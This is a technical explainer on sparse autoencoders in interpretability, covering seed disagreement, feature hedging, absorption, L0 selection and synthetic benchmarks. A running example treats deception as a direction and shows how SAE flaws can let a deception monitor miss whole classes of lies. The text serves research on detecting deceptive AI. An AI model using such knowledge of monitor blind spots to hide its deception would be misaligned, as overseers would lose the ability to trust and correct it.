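The version with the isometry penalty agreed more across seeds than plain TopK but had a slightly higher reconstruction error. Most of this gain came from allowing negative values, and the penalty itself reduced the overlap from 0.63 to 0.53. On the vision model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. None of these SAEs comes close to the near-perfect reconstruction that the theorem assumes, so the theorem can't guarantee that their codes match.

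Allowing negative values made a much larger difference on synthetic data, where it raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.61 to 0.94. That test favored the change because the true codes also had negative values, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent both signs of a feature.

More agreement also didn't make the SAEs better at removing a misleading cue. In one benchmark, researchers delete latents for a spurious attribute, such as gender, from the input to a classifier that should predict something else, such as profession. Plain TopK scored 0.38, the version with the isometry penalty scored 0.35, and the one with the five-step encoder scored 0.29. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" only when latents can't be negative.

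### How far do different training runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found disagreement in other layers, in two other models and with several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. One possible reason is that a penalty can favor one of several codes that reconstruct an activation equally well, while TopK can't. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

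Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in a position paper urging researchers to prioritize consistency between runs. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song's group argued that TopK SAEs are stable, as measured by the cosine similarity between matched directions from two runs.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is based on the share of features that match and the other on average similarity. If 30% of directions matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.73, the average would be 0.81, the same as the TopK average in the table. A cosine of 0.73 is an angle of 43°, close to the 45° between m and q. A high average can therefore include many directions that are little better than a mixture of two features. The experiments also differ in dictionary size and training method.

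Runs disagree more on some latents than on others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text, and each has little effect on its own. As a group, though, they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds, so different runs often learn the same subspace but divide it into different features.

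This is encouraging for common features, but less so when searching for deception. If deliberate lies are rare in the training text, a latent for m could be among the unstable ones. A latent for reassuring wording, which is common, is more likely to recur in every run. Selecting latents that recur could then favour the proxy.

A training constraint can also make SAEs with different seeds learn more similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung achieved this by fixing the inner product between each latent's encoder weights and its dictionary direction at 1. They also report that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because its runs shared a starting point. Runs that start from the same directions can end up with similar dictionaries even if the data don't determine a unique one.

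### When is the single answer m?

If two runs give different directions for deception, at least one of them is not exactly m. Two runs that agree may both have found q, because the loss can favour q in every run. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs and say that such agreement doesn't establish that the runs recovered the true features.

The classical theorems give stronger guarantees, but only for activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions, which a network need not produce. Zhou and Klindt's recovery result requires enough dimensions. They also show that with too few dimensions, an idealised classifier's best representation is generally nonlinear. A dictionary fitted to those activations could be sparse and reproducible without corresponding to the underlying variables.

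Even if the activations are sparse sums of directions, m need not be one of those directions. Suppose separate features represent the intention to mislead and the wish to agree with the user, and later layers respond to the total of the two. An ideal method would recover both features, but the dictionary would not contain the direction that later layers use, which is the sum of the two features' directions. This is possible because the theorems are about recovering the directions that generate the activations, while the definition of m depends on how the network uses those activations.

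None of these guarantees covers features that always occur together. If m and p also keep the same ratio of strengths, their combined contribution always lies along one direction, v. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such data perfectly if they can use at least two latents per token. For example, two latents can have directions 80° to either side of v, each with a value about 2.9 times the strength along v. Their sideways parts cancel, and their sum is exact. Another SAE can do the same in a different plane, with directions almost perpendicular to those of the first.

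A penalty on latent values would exclude these solutions, because a single latent along v is penalized much less. But v is still a mixture of m and p, and the activations contain no information about how to divide it.

If the strengths of m and p vary separately, the data contain more information about their directions. Spielman and colleagues note that independent component analysis, an older family of methods, can separate sources whose strengths are statistically independent. An SAE's loss doesn't include this assumption, and the assumption may be false for m and p if bolder lies come with more reassurance. Without it, separating m and p requires text in which one occurs without the other, or evidence from outside the activations, such as how the answer changes when a researcher removes part of v.

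## Why do features that occur together get mixed into one direction?

An SAE with too few latents or too low an L0 can mix m and p through feature hedging, even if the training text contains enough examples of each on its own to tell them apart. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named the problem and traced it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

### One latent for two features

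Suppose m and p are perpendicular and each has strength 1 when active. The direction for reassuring wording, p, is active on 40% of tokens, and m is active on 10%. Both are active on 8%, so p is active alone on 32% and m alone on 2%. The SAE has a single latent and, for now, no sparsity penalty.

Since p is more common than m, the obvious choice is a latent for p. The SAE can lower its error further by adding some of m to that latent's dictionary direction. When p is active, m is active 20% of the time, and when p is inactive, m is active only 3.3% of the time. If the encoder detects only p, the best guess at the strength of m is therefore 0.2 on tokens with p and 0.033 on the others. The offset b supplies the 0.033 and the dictionary direction supplies the difference of about 0.17, so the direction is proportional to p + 0.17m.

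The error falls further if the encoder responds to m as well. Without the nonlinearity σ, the best single latent lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. We can find it from the covariance matrix:

| | p | m |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| m | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The variance of p is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the variance of m is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and their covariance is 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (4, 1) gives (1, 0.25), which is 0.25 times (4, 1), so 4p + m is a principal component with variance 0.25. The other principal component has variance 0.08. Scaled to unit length, the first is about 0.97p + 0.24m, which is 14° from p. A latent along this direction leaves a mean squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.09 for a latent along p.

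This latent would make a poor lie detector. Its activation is 0.97 on honest reassurance, 1.21 on a reassuring lie, and only 0.24 on a lie without reassurance.

The mixing depends entirely on the covariance. If m and p were independent, both would be active on 4% of tokens, the covariance would be zero and the best direction would be exactly p. If they never occurred together, the covariance would be −0.04 and the best direction would be 0.97p − 0.24m, so the latent for reassuring wording would subtract some of the deception direction whenever it was active.

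Adding a ReLU changes nothing in this example, because the latent's value is never negative. But the linear calculation leaves out the penalty, which increases the loss for every token on which the latent is active and so discourages it from responding to m alone. The calculation also leaves out other latents, one of which could represent m.

A narrow SAE can also mix features that almost never occur together, if their directions are close rather than perpendicular. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified SAE with too few latents, trained on independent features so sparse that two almost never occur together. The reconstruction loss still merges some directions into one latent, which points along the top principal direction of the merged group. For two equally strong directions with a cosine of 0.5, that is the direction halfway between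 them, which has a cosine of 0.87 with each.

### What happens in narrow SAEs?

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on data with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second accompanied it.

| How the second feature occurs | What the latent learns | Does a stronger penalty prevent mixing? |
|---|---|---|
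| Independently of the first | The first feature only | No mixing to prevent |
| More often with the first | The first plus some of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Less often with the first | The first minus some of the second | No |
| Only with the first | The first plus some of the second | No |

In the last case, the second feature accompanied the first feature 20% of the time, and the latent's cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. The principal-component calculation gives a ratio of 0.25 for the same probabilities, so the linear simplification works well here.

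A stronger penalty helps only when mixing makes the latent active more often. If the second feature sometimes occurs alone, a latent that responds to it is active on extra tokens and is penalized for each one. There are no extra tokens if the second feature occurs only with the first. Responding negatively to the second feature doesn't add any either, so the penalty has no effect on negative mixing. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with a weak penalty.

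When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's offset contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of inputs on which that feature was active. As a result, the reconstruction of every input included the second feature, even when the input did not contain it.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old dictionary directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, relative to a copy of the SAE trained for just as long without the extra latents. They then subtracted the movement expected by chance along 64 random directions.

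In tests on Gemma 2 2B using SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but even the widest SAEs showed some. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which fits the toy result that a penalty can prevent some positive mixing.

In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. The old latent had apparently contained some of the stylesheet feature because "rel" and stylesheet links so often occur together.

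We can use the measure to compare SAEs, but not to determine how much of any particular latent is wrong, since the new latents may not match the network's features either. The case for expecting hedging almost everywhere rests on two further assumptions. One is that nearly every feature correlates with some others, which is hard to doubt. The other is that language models have more features than any SAE has latents. This is plausible because even very wide SAEs miss known concepts, but nobody has counted a model's features.

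### Enough latents, but too few active

Adding latents doesn't help if the SAE can't use them together. Suppose the SAE in the running example has one latent along p and another along m, but TopK keeps only one per token. On the 8% of tokens with both features, TopK drops one, which leaves a squared error of 1 on those tokens and an average of 0.08 across all tokens.

If the latent for m tilts towards p, it reconstructs tokens with m alone less well but improves on tokens with both features, which are four times as common. Even a tilt of 1° lowers the average error, to 0.077. The error is lowest, at about 0.009, when the tilt is 41° and the direction is 0.75m + 0.66p. The latent for p doesn't move, because p is alone on 32% of tokens. So the SAE has a correct latent for the proxy and a badly mixed one for the mechanism, although it had enough latents to represent each separately.

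Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features active at once) was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no components of each other. When they made the correlations negative, the components became negative too.

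Negative components could be very common in a language model, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

They also proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected squared error. Some small change always lowers the error, as the 1° tilt did above, so starting the SAE at the correct dictionary won't keep it there.

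The larger toy model had 50 features with randomly generated correlations and a true L0 of 11. At the correct L0, the SAE again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for frequent features were the worst affected. In the two-feature example, the rarer feature was the one affected, so which latents are affected seems to depend on the whole pattern of co-occurrence. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

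Correcting the L0 later in training works if it started too high, but not if it started too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered it gradually from 20 to 11, the SAE ended with the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Why can a standard plot reject the correct dictionary?

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by training each at several values of L0 and plotting reconstruction error against L0. They judge the design with the lowest curve to be the best because they assume that if two SAEs are equally sparse, the one that reconstructs activations better has better features.

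In the 50-feature model, this assumption fails at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a lower squared error than the true one (2.73 against 4.88). With only five latents for about eleven active features, the true dictionary must leave out more than half of them. The mixed dictionary can include part of a missing feature in the latents for features that usually accompany it. At an L0 of 1, the trained latents barely resembled any true feature, yet they reconstructed the inputs better than the true dictionary did.

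A training method that always found the true features would therefore rank below existing methods on a plot at low L0. The same applies to the choice between m and a mixture of m and p, since the mixture reconstructs more per active latent. High error still isn't a good sign, because a dictionary with useless directions can also reconstruct badly. Below the true L0, the plot doesn't show whether lower error comes from better features or from better use of correlations.

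### Finding the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more similar. For instance, two perpendicular directions that each gain a quarter of a unit of p have a cosine of 0.06 instead of 0. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values, compute the average absolute cosine over all pairs of dictionary directions, and choose the L0 with the lowest average. In the 50-feature model, this method chose the true L0, 11.

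They also projected activations onto all the dictionary directions and measured a projection well down the ranking. This projection should be close to zero if the dictionary is correct, and is larger if it has mixed directions.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the second measure pointed to an L0 of about 200 to 250 for BatchTopK SAEs, and the average cosine pointed to a similar or slightly lower value. SAEs near this L0 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify labelled text. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, so many of the latents that researchers have interpreted may be mixtures of features.

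Agreement with sparse probing is encouraging, but it doesn't test the method against known features. The curves are also less clear than in the toy model. On layer 5, the second measure rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat above about 200, so the chosen L0 was at the bend in the curve rather than its minimum. The method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the exact value. It also requires training many SAEs. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

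There may be no single correct L0. Some latents on layer 12 seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, perhaps because the best threshold differs between latents. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model in which training on a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss together recovers the true features, if the two losses are balanced correctly.

A higher L0 also makes the code harder to find. The SAEs on layer 12 had about 32,000 latents in 2,304 dimensions. For a random dictionary of that size, Dossal and colleagues' average-case limit for the lasso is about 111 active directions, roughly half the recommended L0. The limit doesn't apply exactly, because learned dictionaries aren't random and these SAEs don't use the lasso. Still, an L0 high enough to prevent mixing may be too high for the SAE to select the right latents reliably.

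### A benchmark with known features

Toy models with 5 or 50 features are much simpler than language models, but results on language models cannot be checked against known features. Tests on language models can also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, partly by checking its scores against synthetic SAEs of known quality. Two of the tests measure whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others, and Chanin concluded that researchers should not use either to evaluate SAEs. Nelson and colleagues used a test of this kind, so their modified SAEs' low scores may be weak evidence of poor quality.

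*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a much larger synthetic test, with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare, with base frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The features are also randomly correlated with each other.

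They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, matched every latent to the closest true feature, and used an F1 score to measure how well it detected that feature. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself, had the highest average F1, about 0.88, even though it reconstructed activations relatively poorly.

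Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained with labels, while an SAE has to discover the features without them. But the probes' score shows that the information was in the activations and could be extracted linearly.

SAEs based on matching pursuit, by contrast, reconstructed activations best but had poor F1 scores and directions that matched the true features badly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, feature directions overlap more, and most SAEs reconstructed worse. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better, but their features got worse. They apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. So even without co-occurrence, an SAE can reconstruct activations well while representing the true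 features poorly.

Co-occurrence itself had a modest effect. As the correlations grew stronger, most SAEs reconstructed better and detected features slightly worse, as feature hedging predicts. But the benchmark's random correlations are weak, typically about 0.05 in the variables that determine which features are active. The correlation between m and p in the running example is 0.27. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a proxy that nearly always accompanies its mechanism, except through its hierarchies, which are an extreme form of co-occurrence.

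### Is it fair to use narrow SAEs?

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, no SAE in the benchmark can give every feature its own latent. This may make failure inevitable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing as the problem that the benchmark should measure. They argue that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are features, so a useful method has to find clean features under these conditions.

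That is a good reason to test narrow SAEs, but it limits what the results can show. The paper also concludes that the bottleneck is in the design and training of SAEs, because the benchmark's features are linear by construction. But part of the bottleneck is the chosen width, and the main results don't show how much would remain at full width. The width also affects the choice of L0. Most designs did well at an L0 of about 25, below the true value of 34, presumably because many of the active features had no latent.

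Later results on the same benchmark suggest that narrowness harms detection less than it harms directions. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude, working mostly by itself, redesigned the Matryoshka SAE and raised its F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about the same as the probes. One change was an encoder that makes a first estimate of the code and then corrects it once, using what the estimate failed to reconstruct. In a comment on that work, another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method that Claude agents had found. Both methods may be partly fitted to this one synthetic model. On language models, the redesigned SAE's encoder seemed to fail at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and weaker settings gave no clear improvement.

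The directions improved much less. Their average cosine with the true features rose from 0.78 to 0.84. When the researcher supplied the true feature strengths and trained only a decoder with 4,096 directions, the average was still about 0.87. So even perfect detection didn't produce correct directions, just as the encoder that detected only p still led to a direction of p + 0.17m. The decoder lowers its error by including in its directions features that have no latent of their own.

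## Why can a general feature fall silent on its special cases?

Widening an SAE reduces feature hedging but worsens two other faults. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one, so a latent for mathematics in a small SAE may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stays at zero on some of its cases, because a more specific latent represents the general latent's direction there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

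### Why does the general latent switch off?

Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and each has strength 1 when present. The token "short" always contains both, while other words that start with S contain g but not h.

As with m, p and their combination q in a fixed dictionary, one latent along (g + h)/√2 has a lower penalty than separate latents for g and h. If the latent for "short" points in this direction instead of along h, the latent for g can stay at zero on "short". Ignoring shrinkage, the penalty on that token then falls by 0.59λ, from 2λ to 1.41λ. If "short" made up 10% of the tokens, the average penalty would fall by about 0.059λ per token. The loss on other tokens doesn't rise, because "short" always starts with S.

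In the fixed dictionary, q was an extra latent. Here training produces the combined direction by altering a correct latent, and can do so gradually:

| Share of g that the latent for "short" carries | General latent on "short" | Specific latent on "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| half | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| all | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Each small step toward absorption lowers the penalty, so gradient descent can move from the correct dictionary to the absorbed one without the loss rising. Chanin and colleagues proved this for any feature that occurs only with a more general one. Their version of the loss doesn't fix the length of the dictionary directions, so full absorption lowers the loss by λ, instead of 0.59λ, on each token where both features occur.

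Absorption is harder to notice when the specific feature is strong. If h has strength 8 and g has strength 1, the combined latent has a value of 8.06, while separate latents would total 9. Combining them reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.94λ, but the combined direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with g, so it looks almost exactly like a latent for "short" alone.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all of them. When a specific feature occurred only with a general one, the general feature's latent did not activate when the specific feature was present.

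This can happen even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In one variation, the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. On tokens with both, the general latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1, which implies that the specific latent's direction tilted about 18° towards the general feature. These proportions match the running example, where reassuring wording accompanies 95% of the deceptive answers. A latent for m could therefore absorb part of p, and steering with it would then add some reassurance.

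A TopK limit can also lead to absorption, even without a penalty. In a toy model with 12 features, Chanin and colleagues allowed a BatchTopK SAE an average of two latents per token, and it absorbed the general feature. An average of 2.14 features were active, so any latent not needed for one feature could help reconstruct another. The experiment doesn't show whether absorption would persist with enough latents for every active feature.

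### Finding absorption in a language model

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a general feature whose correct value is known for every token, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model.

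No SAE's latents detected first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in sparser SAEs rarely activated on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did. Latents in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but made more false detections.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to be a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short"; a latent for variants of that word did instead. This second latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

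An ablation experiment showed that the model used this component. Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Ablating the latent for "short" had by far the largest effect, but almost none after they removed the probe's direction from it. Later layers were therefore getting the first letter from a latent that most people would have labelled "short".

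To measure how common this is, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but all of a letter's main latents missed. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger ablation effect than any other and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. About one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass the cosine threshold, so most of the evidence comes from the ablation.

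The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or in which the general latent is weakly active. The measurement also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer.

Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found it in SAEs they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a very high rate, 0.49, for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40.

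*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It measures how much of the probe's direction comes from other latents, instead of relying on ablation. This kind of measure works at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed part.

### When a general latent splits completely

Splitting can be fairly harmless. In one layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". A researcher can find both and combine them. Chanin and colleagues detected such splits by checking whether adding one more latent to a probe raised its F1 by more than 0.03.

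A split is more serious if it leaves only specific latents and no general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the model's behaviour may depend on the general category. If deception split this way, the dictionary would have latents for lies about money, lies about health and so on, each containing some of m, but no latent for m itself.

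Adding more latents doesn't solve this. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, the penalised loss has an optimum with at most one active latent per token. Whenever two latents are active, a single latent along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. A very wide dictionary would therefore approach a list of the distinct activations in the data rather than the network's features.

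### Why can't a parent and its child both survive?

Dorrell's condition on the cosines in an optimal dictionary also rules out separate latents for a general feature and its special case. The theory covers the penalised loss with freely chosen nonnegative codes, so it does not account for errors made by a one-pass encoder.

Dividing each latent's values by their mean and subtracting 1 normalises them, so that each latent averages 0 over all tokens and has the value −1 when it is off. Each token on which a chosen latent is off gives a list of the other latents' normalised values. The condition is that the convex hull of these lists (the set of all their weighted averages) contains the list of cosines between the chosen latent's direction and the others' directions, with the signs reversed.

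With only two latents, each list is a single number and the hull is a range. Suppose the second latent is 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, so its normalised value is 9 when it is on and −1 when it is off. If the second latent is sometimes on and sometimes off while the first is off, the range is −1 to 9. That includes every possible cosine, so the two directions can be at any angle.

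Now let the first latent detect "starts with S" and the second detect "short". Whenever the first is off, the second is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine would then have to be exactly 1, making the two directions identical, so a dictionary that keeps them distinct can't be optimal. Because the general latent is positive whenever the specific one is, we can always lower it slightly and move the difference into the specific latent, as in the table above.

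Absorption turns the pair into a latent for "short" and a latent for "starts with S but isn't 'short'". The specific latent is now sometimes on while the general one is off, which restores the range. Splitting also meets the condition, because it replaces the general latent with latents for categories that never occur together.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using text from the same source as its training data. He found no violations among 14 million ordered pairs of latents, drawn from about 3,700 latents that were each active on more than 0.5% of tokens. Lowering the activity cutoff increased the number of pairs to 77 million, and again none violated the condition.

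This result doesn't show that the latents are clean. The condition rules out strict hierarchies, so an SAE that has absorbed or split all of its hierarchies will pass. A single token with the child on and the parent off can also be enough to pass a pairwise test. In Chanin and colleagues' 95% example, separate latents for the true features would pass, but the SAE still partly absorbed one of them.

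The test is more informative on data that differ from the training text. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responds to French words in English text, so it is active almost everywhere on French Wikipedia. There, it is active every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" is active. On English text, the grammatical latent is nearly always active without the French one. Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers and found no violations at layers 7 and 9, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

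Dorrell therefore suggests using the conditions as a low-compute check on whether a dictionary still fits the data. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, they don't account for particular encoders, and the tests covered only pairs and some larger sets. Even so, a researcher who trains an SAE on web text and then monitors a model that writes code could use the check as a warning that the latents' meanings have changed.

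### When do the special cases disappear instead?

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. The paper derives a formula for when this outcome gives the lower loss.

In their model, a family such as fruit has a shared direction v, and each member has the direction v + αrᵢ. The rᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors for the details that distinguish the members, and α sets the strength of those details. The objective is the squared error, without the ½, plus a fixed cost c for each active latent. If k members are present, the SAE has two simple options:

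- One latent for each member reconstructs everything and costs kc.
- A single latent along v costs c but loses the details, which adds an error of α²k.

The single latent is cheaper when

c > α²k/(k − 1)

With three members present and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. At c = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with separate latents and 1.25 with the single latent, so minimizing the loss discards the details.

If only one member is present, the latent for that member is always the better choice, because using it also takes just one active latent and loses no detail. Its direction, v + αr, contains the shared direction, just as the absorbed latent for "short" contains g. Both kinds of absorption therefore arise because they represent more of the activation per active latent. Which one occurs depends on how many special cases appear together.

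The formula predicted the changeover to within about 5% in all 30 synthetic settings, but this check compared the same two quantities that define the formula. In a better test, using trained TopK SAEs, the changeover came within one step of the predicted latent budget in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had families of 16 members, and the SAEs kept a shared latent alongside latents for the details.

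The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on Pythia-160M that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41. They attributed this mainly to differences in family size and developed a new measure based on the dictionary directions. On held-out families, the new measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Testing on held-out families makes this more convincing, but they used a different version of the measure at each layer and studied only one small model. So far, the formula is better at explaining why details can disappear than at predicting which ones will.

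### Do Matryoshka SAEs solve the problem?

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption because each nested group must reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the inner group and the latent for "short" is outside it. If the general latent switched off on "short", the inner group's reconstruction would miss g as well as h, and half its squared error would rise from 0.5 to 1. With "short" on 10% of tokens, that would add 0.05 to the average loss. The general latent stays on because, at λ = 0.1, absorption would lower the average sparsity penalty by only about 0.016, even if the penalty applied to both the inner group and the full SAE.

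Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups. The table compares SAEs with an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

They also trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words and names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" but also kept a general latent without such gaps.

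The nested groups slightly worsened reconstruction and increased training time by about 50%. The inner groups are also narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Changing the weights on the groups' losses improved the balance between the two problems, but both remained.

First letters are also a favourable test because they are common enough to get latents in an early group, while deliberate deception may be too rare. The nested loss protects a general latent only from latents in later groups. The last group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE adds almost 35,000 latents. If the latents for m and for lies about money are both in that group, no part of the loss requires the latent for m to work without the other.

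### What absorption does to a search for m

In the running example, the latent for m misses 150 of 1,000 deceptive answers. Suppose those 150 are exactly the answers that lie about money. The latent will still look correct, because the texts that activate it most will all be deceptive and it detects 85% of the deceptive answers. But if a bank uses it to monitor a model, and 80% of that model's lies are about money, the detection rate falls to 20%.

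Ablation can mislead in the same way. The general latent is already zero on lies about money, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. A researcher might conclude that those lies don't depend on m, when the narrower latent is supplying m.

Interventions on first letters gave similarly uneven results. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the one for another letter. With the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they didn't establish that it was the cause.

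The missed cases are therefore more informative than the detected ones. If the 150 missed lies had nothing in common, the latent might be noisy. If they are all about money, and another latent that contains some of m is active on them, absorption is the likely explanation. A monitor would then need to track both latents.

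## Why can a surface cue win over the process it accompanies?

Feature hedging and absorption distort directions that an SAE has at least partly learned, but an SAE can also leave a direction out of its dictionary entirely. Even if m and p are perpendicular and often occur apart, the SAE may learn p, the direction for reassuring wording, and miss m, the direction that makes the answer false, because a latent for p lowers the loss more.

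### How much does one latent lower the loss?

Earlier examples used the rule that a latent for a direction of size a lowers the loss on a token by ½(a − λ)². The rule holds if all feature directions are perpendicular, so that the latents don't interact. Without the latent, the feature adds ½a² to the loss. With the latent at its best value, a − λ, the error and the penalty together come to ½λ² + λ(a − λ), which is lower by ½(a − λ)². If the feature occurs on a fraction f of tokens, the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

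½f(a − λ)²

if a is larger than λ, and by nothing otherwise.

Let λ be 1. Representing a cue of size 5 that occurs on 1% of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.08. Representing a mechanism of size 2 that occurs on 0.01% of tokens lowers it by 0.00005. The cue's reduction is 1,600 times as large, with frequency contributing a factor of 100 and size a factor of 16. To match the cue at its current size, the mechanism would have to occur on 16% of tokens.

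The penalty widens the gap. Without it, the sizes would contribute a factor of 25/4 instead of 16, and the ratio would be 625. As λ rises towards 2, the ratio grows without limit, and from 2 upwards a latent for the mechanism gives no benefit. A TopK SAE has no penalty, so its ratio is 625, provided the mechanism is among the k strongest features on its tokens. If k stronger features are always present on those tokens, a latent for the mechanism again gives no benefit.

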